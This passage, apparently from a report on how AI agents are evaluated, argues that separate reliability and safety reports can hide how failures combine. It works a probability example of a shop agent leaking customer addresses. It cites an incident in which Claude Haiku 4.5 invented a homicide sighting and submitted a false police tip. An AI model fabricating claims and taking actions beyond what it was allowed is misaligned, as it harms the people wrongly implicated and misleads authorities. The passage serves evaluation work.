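If a supplier can't answer the third and fourth questions, the shop would be wise to start with read-only access and keep a person in charge of refunds, even though the agent may not be dangerous.

### Could separate reports hide how failures combine?

Some failures are dangerous only in combination, and separate reports could hide this. When Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about a homicide, it both invented a sighting and submitted a form it shouldn't have. Separate reports on hallucination and agents' actions would list these as one more false statement and one more web form, and neither entry would look as serious as the incident was.

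The numbers can be misleading in the same way. Suppose the shop's agent mistakes a stranger for the account holder in 1 percent of conversations and skips a required security question in 2 percent. An address leaks only when both happen. If the two mistakes are unrelated, that is 20 leaks in every 100,000 conversations. But if the same confusing conversations tend to cause both mistakes, there could be as many as 1,000 leaks, even though the two separate scores would be the same.

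This is a good reason to test the whole job from start to finish, but not to go back to a single score. Averaging 1 percent and 2 percent gives 1.5 percent, from which the shop learns even less about leaks. The shop needs a count of the leaks, with each one listed under every heading that contributed to it. Pan and colleagues similarly recommend measuring everything an agent does during a task as well as the final result.

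The EU code shows that a report can cover reliability and safety under separate headings and still connect them. It treats hallucination as a possible cause of larger dangers, requires companies to write scenarios for how each systemic risk could arise, and notes that one systemic risk can trigger others. A company that sells a simple shopping agent could write a similar report in a page or two.

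It would also help to keep all the headings in one document, instead of splitting content safety from severe risks as Google did for Gemini 3 Pro.
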